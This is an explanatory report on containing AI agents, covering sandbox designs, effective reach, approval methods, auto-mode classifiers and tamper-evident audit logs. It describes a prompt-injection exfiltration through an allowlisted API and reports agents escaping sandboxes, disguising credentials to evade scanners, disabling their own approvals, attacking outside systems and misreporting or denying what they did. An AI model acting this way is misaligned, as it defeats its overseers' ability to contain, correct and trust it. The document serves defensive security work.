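| | Short-lived server container | Operating-system sandbox | Local virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | claude.ai, when Claude runs code during a chat | Claude Code, a coding agent on the user's machine | Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work |
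| Off by default | Access to the user's machine, and storage that outlasts the session | Network access, and writing outside the workspace | Access to the user's files, except a chosen folder and Claude's settings folder |
| What enforces it | gVisor, on Anthropic's servers | The user's operating system, through Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux | The hypervisor, with further controls inside the VM |
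| What the agent can damage if the boundary holds | The session's own files | The workspace | The chosen folder |
| What a broken boundary would expose | Anthropic's systems and other customers' sessions | The user's machine | The user's machine |

The server container puts the user's machine at the least risk, but it also limits the agent, which can't access the files on that machine. The container mainly protects Anthropic and its other customers. Much of the preparation was ordinary security work, such as configuring networks and authenticating internal services.

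Claude Code can't work that way, because developers want it to edit their own projects. It originally allowed reading and asked the user to approve each write, command or network connection, but within weeks users were paying less attention to the requests. Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox, which reduced requests by 84%. The agent can still read broadly, so the network block is important. If someone opens a connection to an outside service, any secret the agent can read could be sent through it.

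Claude Code also has a weak point outside the sandbox, where a process with more privileges decides whether to sandbox each command. A planted instruction or a careless approval can lead this process to run a command without the sandbox. In terms of freezing, a party outside the agent still adds the grant, but text from the agent can influence that party.

Cowork is for people who may not be able to judge a shell command, so its boundary doesn't depend on their approval. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the VM, including the loop that passes tool calls back and forth, and nothing outside could grant an exception. Two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside its kernel, so they would hold even if the agent took full control inside the VM. But when the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and left only code execution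 inside. Anthropic says this made little difference to security because the VM still controls which files and network the agent's code can reach.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the VM, partly because some of them need to work with databases on the user's machine. The VM no longer limits what those servers do. It treats them like any other software a user might install, and leaves administrators to decide which to enable.

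Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The no-delete mode would stop the code-repair prototype from emptying its output folder. One drawback of the VM is that a company's own security software cannot monitor activity inside it.

Anthropic reports that standard components, such as hypervisors and gVisor, were reliable in all three products, and that the failures were in software it wrote itself. This is a company's account of its own products, but the pattern is plausible because attackers have tested the standard components for much longer.

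#### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Some of these failures happened before the agent had done anything. When a user opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code before the user had answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings file at startup, and that file could include commands to run automatically. A developer who opened a stranger's repository just to review it could therefore run the stranger's code before agreeing to trust the folder.

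Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration. The model had no part in these failures, so training it differently would not have helped. "Off by default" therefore has to include the harness's own start-up. The code-repair prototype's harness should load its settings from outside the repository and treat everything in the repository as data.

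### Effective reach

The set of grants, *G*, lists what the agent may do directly. Its effective reach is everything it can bring about by combining those grants, including through the services they let it contact. More exactly, the effective reach *R* is the smallest set that satisfies two conditions:

- *R* contains every effect that *G* permits directly.
- If *R* contains starting a program or contacting a service, it also contains everything the agent can get that program or service to do.

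To work out *R*, the agent's effective reach, an operator starts from *G*, adds what the permitted programs and services can do, then adds what those can reach in turn, and continues until nothing new appears. In practice, an operator can't do this completely for a large outside service, because only the service's owner has a full list of its functions. *R* can also grow while *G* is frozen, for example when a permitted service adds a way to share files.

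#### Files that left through an approved address

Cowork had this kind of failure, which outside researchers reported to Anthropic. Its VM could send traffic only to addresses on an allowlist. The list included Anthropic's own API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. Customers can also use that API to upload files to their accounts.

An attacker's file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to that account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its list of permitted destinations.

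Claude had permission to read the workspace and to contact Anthropic. Together, these permissions unintentionally made it possible to send the user's files to a stranger without anyone breaking out of the VM.

Anthropic now considers each allowlist entry a grant of capability, because an attacker who controls the agent can do anything the agent can do through an approved address. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. In this case, an agent allowed to contact Anthropic could also upload files to any Anthropic account. To know what an entry allows, an operator has to check everything the service does, not only the function the agent needs.

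CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, similarly distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. It describes an agent whose permissions specified which part of a gym's booking service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. CoSAI recommends tying each action to the person the agent acts for, the resource and the conditions.

Anthropic's fix is a new proxy that inspects requests to the API and passes only those carrying a token that belongs to the VM's session, so it rejects requests with anyone else's key. The proxy also blocks certain requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. It runs inside the VM because the servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. This placement is probably a weakness, since an agent that took full control of the VM might be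 able to interfere with the proxy.

#### Files that run later

An agent can also affect things outside its sandbox through the files it leaves behind. Docker, which makes widely used container software, warns that some project files, such as build scripts, editor settings and the settings of other AI agents, can run code when a developer saves a version, builds the program or opens the project in an editor. Some of these files don't appear in the usual summary of changes, so Docker advises developers to check them separately before doing any of these things.

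For the code-repair prototype, which can't contact any service, the largest part of its effective reach is the code it leaves for people to run later. If it could save a build script in its output folder and a developer later ran it, the script would run with the developer's access, after the sandbox was gone. Restricting the prototype to existing source files would rule out the more obvious cases. The repaired source code would still run eventually, so someone has to review it as carefully as code from a stranger.

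### Scoring a sandbox from 0 to 4

Since "sandboxed" can describe anything from a read-only folder to a separate machine, comparisons need something more specific. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project first published in March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the running program, limits on resources, files, network, credentials, control over particular actions, and records of what the agent did. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4, depending on how hard the limit is to bypass. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the scores, and its entries for the network show the difference between them:

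| Score | Meaning | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Full access |
| 1 | The program can ignore or bypass the limit | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the limit, and the operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic whether or not programs cooperate |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | A kernel filter on addresses |
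| 4 | The thing to protect, or the means of reaching it, is absent | No network connection exists |

A list of forbidden commands scores only 1, because an agent can usually get the same result with a different command. A limit with a built-in way around it also scores at most 1. No layer enforced inside the sandbox can score higher than the isolation of the program, since a program that escapes is no longer bound by that layer. This rule doesn't apply to a credential proxy outside the sandbox.

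Scoring the seven layers separately makes gaps easier to see. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in small VMs, scores 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because programs inside a VM can read any secrets stored there. The project's author considers a strong VM with an open network and readable credentials the most common arrangement, and says it gives a false sense of security. No single product covers all seven layers, so the author recommends combining products and taking the best score in each layer. This method seems optimistic, because it assumes the products work together without opening new gaps.

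The approved-domain case shows that a strength score can miss a weakness in a control. According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the taxonomy treats data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials all have strength scores of at least 2. Cowork's original design would probably have met that standard, but the files still got out because the proxy didn't distinguish finely enough between requests. The taxonomy scores this separately as granularity, from 0 to 3. A list of permitted addresses gets 2, and a proxy that inspects the content of each request gets 3. Anthropic's fix raised the granularity score from 2 to 3.

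The published scores need some caution. The author describes the taxonomy as a first version awaiting review, and under the guide, any score based only on documents is preliminary. The *TechRadar* article, whose author runs the software company Coder, reports that nearly all of the 26 product entries came from documentation rather than hands-on tests. It also notes that the taxonomy has no layer for responding to a containment failure, such as by cancelling credentials automatically.

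Claude Code's score of 3 for isolation is also questionable, because Anthropic describes a process that can run a command outside the sandbox. Under the guide's own rule, that looks like a way around the limit and might cap the score at 1.

### Is good isolation enough?

Even a well-designed boundary can contain mistakes, and models are getting better at finding them. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of container escapes. Frontier models exploited well-known configuration errors in the benchmark but, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, did not solve the hardest scenarios or discover new flaws.

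Later evidence is less reassuring. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits. The tester suspected that GPT-5.6-Cyber would break out of a virtual machine, and it did so often enough to leave no doubt. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf VM cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills because too many of its features could contain a flaw, even one as harmless-looking as a display. This is an argument for removing every feature the agent doesn't need, as Firecracker does for simulated devices. It also means that a 4 for isolation doesn't guarantee containment.

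In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes the wider dispute over these incidents. Many AI safety researchers saw an alignment failure, meaning that the models did not behave as their developers intended, and expect this to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Most security practitioners saw companies neglecting basic precautions.

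McKerchar, writing for Sophos, calls the OpenAI case more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. The *TechRadar* article likewise claims that events would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Both writers work for technology companies, and Sophos sells security products, but the facts of the incidents lend their view considerable support.

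In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) tries to assess the arguments as a cryptographer. Some of what he reports favours the security side, such as OpenAI's failure to patch a known flaw in a Linux kernel. But in a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes had left instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He argues that if agents used email or Slack instead of the package store, the same behaviour could produce a worm, a program that spreads from one system to the next.

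The shared store could be seen as a gap in the isolation, to be closed by giving each agent its own copy. That is a good solution for software packages but not for email, because an agent that handles email has to exchange messages with others. Those other agents are then part of what it can reach, even if no agent escapes its sandbox.

Anthropic accepts part of each side's argument. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, attributed the company's own incidents to a failure of operational security and to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment of four incidents, Anthropic said it believes none would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But it also maintains that Claude should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail.

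The incidents are a good reason to want both. The environments were supposed to have no internet access, but someone misconfigured them, so the model's behaviour was the only protection left. That protection is still unreliable. When Anthropic recreated one incident in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Resistance to prompt injection is also imperfect. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

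AI as Normal Technology argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that they won't keep working on more capable agents without further investment. This seems the most defensible reading so far. How much isolation helps also depends on the task. An agent that manages someone's correspondence has to contact other people, and much of the harm it could do would go through those same channels. The code-repair prototype can do its whole job without contacting anyone, so isolation can remove almost all of its reach beyond the patch it hands back.

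## Who may switch a capability on, and how well does approval work?

The code-repair prototype can do without a network only while everything it needs is already in the sandbox. Suppose the failing test depends on a package, a bundle of ready-made code, that nobody installed. Someone or something outside the agent then has to decide whether it may have the package, usually in one of four ways:

| Method | Who holds the authority | How the agent can influence the decision |
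|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The user | By how it words its requests, and how many it makes |
| A person approves a bounded session | The user or operator, once, before the work starts | By the plan it proposes, but not after approval |
| A fixed policy decides | Whoever wrote the policy | Only if it can edit the policy or something the policy relies on |
| A classifier decides, usually a language model that allows or blocks each action | Whoever chose the classifier and set its rules | By anything the classifier reads |

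### Approving every action

Anthropic found in its usage data that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the users, the requests or how approvals were counted.

Neither figure proves that people approve carelessly. If 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. The relevant measure is how often people refuse dangerous requests, which Anthropic tested with 1,053 paid testers. They did coding work in a practice environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request.

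Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused six of the commands that the approver let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers also became less careful as requests accumulated, which developers call approval fatigue. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline could be because testers who get through 50 requests differ from those who stop sooner. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so real users may well do better than 13.6%. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for the result to be reassuring about manual approval.

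New users of Claude Code fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. Experienced users do so roughly twice as often, but Anthropic says they also interrupt the agent more while it works. A summary on the website jc-aiwiki puts the interruption rate at 5% for users with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users.

Users seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble. Part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste, according to the study's text, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). Unlike approval, watching lets people step in only after the agent has started, which is too late if nobody can undo the action.

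### Approving a session

A person can instead approve a boundary once and let the agent work freely inside it, as with Claude Code's network-off sandbox. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, but it doesn't explain how it measured this, and the figure doesn't show whether accidents fell. At that rate, a user who would have faced 50 requests would face about eight, which may help because people were more attentive early in a session.

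Users also reject larger decisions more often. In Anthropic's data, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections must reflect preference, since a user can dislike a safe plan.

Session approval uses one decision to cover every combination of the permitted actions, including combinations the person never considered. The approval is therefore only as good as the person's estimate of what the agent can actually do.

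### Leaving it to rules or a classifier

A fixed policy applies the same rule to every request, and the agent cannot argue its way around it, but people write very broad policies. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can.

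Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of the checks:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching, along with any narrow rules the user has written. Auto mode sets aside rules that would allow arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, because the developer can review them later.
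3. Everything else goes to the classifier. A fast filter that leans towards blocking looks at the action first, and if it objects, the model reasons about the case before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

The second step would be too generous for the code-repair prototype, since it would let the agent rewrite a failing test.

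The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This stops the agent from arguing for an action, and it keeps text planted in a file or web page away from the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse when it also received the explanations and results. One drawback of leaving them out is that the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

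Anthropic's claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions comes from a test on 52 real examples. In each, Claude went beyond what the user wanted while trying to help, and either an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Auto mode's classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The test also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

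In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says it has found no fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

The 89% from the study with paid testers is not an improvement on the 83%, because those commands were written to be obviously dangerous. Other evidence from 2026 is favourable but has its own limits:

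- Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people using the two modes may have been doing different work.
- Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set it hadn't.
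- Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any approver, so this result mostly reflects the models.

This evidence suggests that a classifier is better than a tired person but worse than a careful one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

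A classifier also makes the worst case harder to work out. An operator can read *G* under a fixed policy to see what the agent may do, but with a classifier, *G* effectively includes everything the classifier might approve by mistake. Auto mode has a category of actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs there.

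### One missing package

The operator of the code-repair prototype could supply the missing package in three ways, which differ a great deal in what else they allow.

Open network access is the quickest option. The new grant would be (connect, any address), and the agent could install the package itself. It could also send the source code to anyone, and instructions planted on any web page could reach the model. Allowing only the public package repository gives limited protection, because such repositories also accept uploads. In one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software.

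A package mirror is a server that holds copies of selected packages, and here the operator runs it. The grant then covers only (download, the mirror, this package in this version). The mirror has to reject uploads from agents, because the agents in Green's example used a shared package store to leave instructions for each other. It should also not fetch unlisted packages from outside, or the agent could choose any package available, including an attacker's.

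The third option is for a person to download the one file, check that it matches the published version, and put it in a read-only folder in the sandbox. *G* then gains permission to read that folder but gets no network access. This is slow, especially if the package needs a dozen others.

None of these options makes the package itself safe. Its code runs with the tests and has the same access, so a malicious package could tamper with the repair. But without an outside connection, it can't send any data out.

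For a single repair, fetching the file by hand is the best choice. A team that runs the prototype every day would be better off with a mirror, because people who have to fetch packages constantly will probably stop checking them. The mirror could adopt auto mode's default rule, which allows packages already in the project's manifest (its list of required packages). The manifest would then have to be read-only, or the agent could approve its own request by adding a package to it.

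### Expiry and withdrawal

A grant can include an expiry as well as limits, for example (download, the mirror, this package, until the run ends). Expiry is compatible with freezing by default because it only shrinks *G*.

Permissions accumulate if they don't expire. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share with standing rules for shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. An old approval can also become wrong when the tool it covers changes. Anthropic warns that a tool on someone else's server can start behaving differently at any time after a user approves it.

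When someone withdraws a grant early by deleting its line from the table, the harness still has to check each call against the current *G*, close connections opened under the old grant, and stop programs started under it. It also needs a separate way to cancel credentials. Claude Cowork gives its virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for one session, and cancelling that token leaves the user's own login intact.

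Withdrawing a capability affects only what the prototype does next. If the prototype loses access to the package mirror, the package it installed is still there, and nobody can recall data that has already left.

### Restoring access after a failure

Developers face the same decision on a larger scale when a model misuses something they allowed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI was using internally on a limited basis. OpenAI's existing tests had missed some of the model's behaviour. It once got past its sandbox and published results it had been told to post only internally, and another time it disguised a credential so that a scanner wouldn't block it. OpenAI noted that each step in a sequence of actions can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome, which is a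 problem for any method that approves one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of their sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The user then decides whether the work should continue, so too many false alarms could bring back approval fatigue. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

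To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This evidence is fairly thin, because OpenAI published no catch rate and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One of the low-severity misses also looks more serious if the aim is to freeze an agent's grants. The model started a second agent session with a setting that turns off approvals and the sandbox, although it didn't need that setting. This may have done no damage, but an agent that can do it can add to its own grants.

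Anthropic has restored access in stages, depending on the risk. In August 2026, after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, it resumed most of the training it had paused but kept some high-risk training environments off until someone could review them or a better classifier was ready. Its cybersecurity evaluations would run without internet access by default. Before making an exception for a pre-release model, Anthropic would determine whether it could reliably detect and stop runs that left their declared scope.

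In October, Anthropic extended this condition from cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations to all internal evaluations, after finding that Claude models had misused real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the earlier incidents. Even so, Search Engine Journal reports that live internet access will stay off in all internal evaluations until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour.

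Anthropic's condition is stricter than OpenAI's because the monitoring must be shown to work before access returns. It is probably easier for Anthropic to accept, since many evaluations can run offline, whereas OpenAI's staff wanted the model for their work. The condition still limits testing. Public tests of web search normally use the live internet, and Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline.

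The new measures blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them. This test was necessary but easy, since Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. Testing the monitors on attacks the developer has never seen, like the ones Apollo held back, would better show how they handle new behaviour. Neither Search Engine Journal nor The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* gives a figure for what counts as reliable. Without one, outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic has met its own condition for turning the internet back on.

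## What does a harness log record, and can the record be trusted?

Monitors and later audits both depend on a record of what the agent did. The code-repair prototype's harness adds an entry to its log for every call the model proposes, including the calls it refuses. When the model tried to change the expected date in the failing test, the entry could have looked like this (the values are invented):

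| Field | Value | What an auditor can't determine without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Whether the call came before or after a change in the grants |
| Run | `repair-0412` | Which task the agent was doing, and so what its scope was |
| Agent | Main agent, version 0.3 | Whether the main agent or a helper made the call |
| Grants in force | Read the repository, write to the output folder, run the tests | Whether the decision was correct at that moment |
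| Requested action | `write_file` | What kind of action the agent attempted |
| Arguments | Path: `tests/test_dates.py`; hash of the new contents | Which file the agent wanted to change, and how |
| Decision | Refused | Whether the harness tried to stop the call |
| Rule applied | Path is outside the output folder | Whether the refusal came from the intended rule or from a mistake in the policy |
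| Result | Nothing written; refusal notice sent to the model | Whether the refusal worked |

Some of these fields are easy to leave out. Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. These include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. If the log omitted the file path, an attempt to rewrite a test would look the same as an attempt to save a repair in the wrong place.

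Zhao and colleagues also set out what an auditor should do when a field is missing. Before anyone reads the log, the auditor needs to specify the claim to be checked, the policy and period it covers, the records and their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Suppose the claim is that the prototype wrote only to its output folder in October. One reliable record of a write elsewhere that month contradicts it. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every write and that every write went to that folder. In any other case the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. A lost log is a failure of record-keeping, but it doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule.

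### Four records of the same run

Suppose the prototype finishes and tells the operator that it has fixed the date function and that all tests pass. Four records bear on whether this is true:

- **The agent's own report** is the final message. The model generates it, and nothing forces it to match what happened.
- **The transcript** shows the tool calls and their results in order, often with the model's written reasoning.
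- **The harness's decisions** show which calls it allowed or refused, and under which rule.
- **Outside evidence** comes from something other than the agent and its harness, such as a network log, the operating system's record of file changes, or a fresh run of the tests on another machine.

The agent's own report is the weakest of the four. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents fail. The agents ran on separate virtual machines and had email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system contradicted it, such as deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the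 secret was gone.

The study was exploratory, so it shows that such reports occur but not how often. Its agents could also edit every file in their workspace, including their instructions and daily logs. Those logs therefore couldn't serve as independent evidence against the agents' reports.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) reports 62 trials in which code planted in the workspace ran while an agent was working. Only 13 of the agents' final reports mentioned the security issue, and three of those denied that the code had run. Independent file-system logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those three trials. Inspecting the workspace afterwards wasn't reliable either, because some agents had deleted or overwritten the file showing that the code had run.

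Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish soft from hard evidence in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. Soft evidence depends on something the model wrote being correct, while ordinary software can check hard evidence without relying on the model. A model's claim that all tests pass is soft evidence, even if its reasoning supports it, while a new run of the test suite is hard evidence. They propose that a harness should accept a patch only if it has a record of the changed file, the test command and the test result, all tied to the same version of the code. The tests still have to be sound, so the prototype must not be able to edit them.

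The transcript and the record of the harness's decisions are better evidence than the agent's report, but they show a test run only as one `run_tests` call and its output. An auditor needs records from the operating system or the sandbox to find out what the repaired code did during that call.

Evidence from outside the log also has limits. In an example constructed by Zhao and colleagues, a firm's mail server shows four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The server's record shows only that somebody sent the email, so the firm would need another record, such as one identifying the program that connected, to find out who.

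### How common are good logs?

Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available agent projects, from a list fixed on 23 March 2026. Of these, 67 were open source, and Wei assessed the other three from public material. The projects kept these kinds of security record:

| Audit record | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Basic text logs | 35% |
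| Structured records of who did what, and when | 20% |
| Tamper-evident records, designed to reveal later changes | 5% |

Isolation was much more common. Only 17% of the projects ran actions directly on the host with no isolation. Many developers apparently limit the damage an agent can do before they set up a way to find out what it did.

These shares are approximate because 5% of 70 is only three or four projects and the sample wasn't random. Wei may also have missed some logging features, since language models helped locate evidence in the code and the method allowed reading only part of the code in large projects. Human researchers rechecked 15 projects, with 94% agreement on individual fields before they resolved the differences.

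Better-known systems record more. Ng and colleagues checked the public documentation of 11 products and tools and one benchmark harness. Of these 12 systems, seven kept structured logs, nine captured file changes, and 11 captured tool output. But only two, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and the OSWorld benchmark, had documented checks that a task had to pass before it counted as complete. The others mostly collected evidence and left the user to examine it.

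A log can be structured and still lack the fields an audit needs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs from three benchmarks through a program that checks rules about the order of events. A typical rule was that an agent may delete something only after an approval. The records almost never contained approvals:

| Benchmark | Records with an explicit approval | Real timestamps |
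|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0 of 6,899 | None |
| STAC, a set of multi-step attacks | 6 of 483 | None |
| R-Judge, a set of labelled agent records | 2 of 571 | None |

Without approvals, the rule about deletions flagged every deletion. The full set of rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks that were replayed, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. Rules with time limits, such as requiring consent within the past day, couldn't be tested on these records.

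These benchmarks were built to measure whether attacks succeed, so their gaps don't prove that logs from deployed agents are equally poor. AgentDojo gives the agent one user message at the start, which leaves the user no chance to approve a later step. By contrast, τ-bench requires agents to confirm changes with a customer, and Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of its 1,980 records. They recommend recording twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp, an approval number, the source of the data, and the state before and after. The harness has all of this when it carries out a call, so recording it should take little extra work.

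The content of a log can also cause an automated check to give the wrong verdict, even if the harness copied it correctly. Kekatos and colleagues tried a rule that flagged payments to anyone who hadn't appeared in earlier account data. Planting one line of text that made the attacker look like an existing contact reversed the verdict in 94% of the banking runs the rule had flagged. When the rule trusted a contact only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made, this fell to zero, and the rule flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still get past the check.

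Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Zhao and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), the article also doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

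The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, and with a secure function it is practically impossible to find a different text that gives it too. Each log entry *r*ᵢ gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the two pieces are joined, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Here are three entries from the prototype's log, with invented four-character hashes in place of the much longer real ones. In the last column, someone has changed the second entry from "refused" to "allowed" and recalculated the chain:

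| Entry | Original contents | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `dates.py`: allowed | `7c1e` | `7c1e` |
| 2 | Write to the test file: refused | `b042` | `5fd9` |
| 3 | Write the repair to the output folder: allowed | `e8a3` | `19c6` |

If the person changes the entry but leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates the chain will see that entry 2 no longer matches `b042`. If the person also replaces the later hashes, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in `19c6` instead of `e8a3`. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the final hash with a copy of `e8a3` that the person couldn't change.

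The latest hash therefore has to be stored where neither the agent nor anyone else who might rewrite the log can reach it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for agents, gives operators the latest hash to put in external storage that doesn't allow changes. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which covers robots controlled by language models, explains that the interval between external copies determines how much recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. It suggests storing a copy after every privileged action in high-risk settings. The prototype's runs are short, so its harness could send out a copy of the hash after every refusal and at the end of each run.

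Where the copy is stored also determines whom the auditor has to trust. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's control still requires trusting the operator. An outside copy would need to be kept by someone the operator can't direct.

Hash chains are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents, and notes that a related structure is used across the internet to log the certificates that identify websites. A log can use a hash chain and still allow personal data to be deleted. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of the sensitive content, so an operator can erase the content later and still verify the chain.

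### Why an intact chain can still be false or incomplete

A hash chain protects a log entry only after the harness writes it, so it cannot correct a false entry or recover an event the harness never recorded.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

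Harnesses can also leave things out by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. SWE-agent rejected these replies because of their format, but a similar bug in the prototype's harness could hide calls refused for lack of permission, which are the ones an auditor is looking for. Only 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

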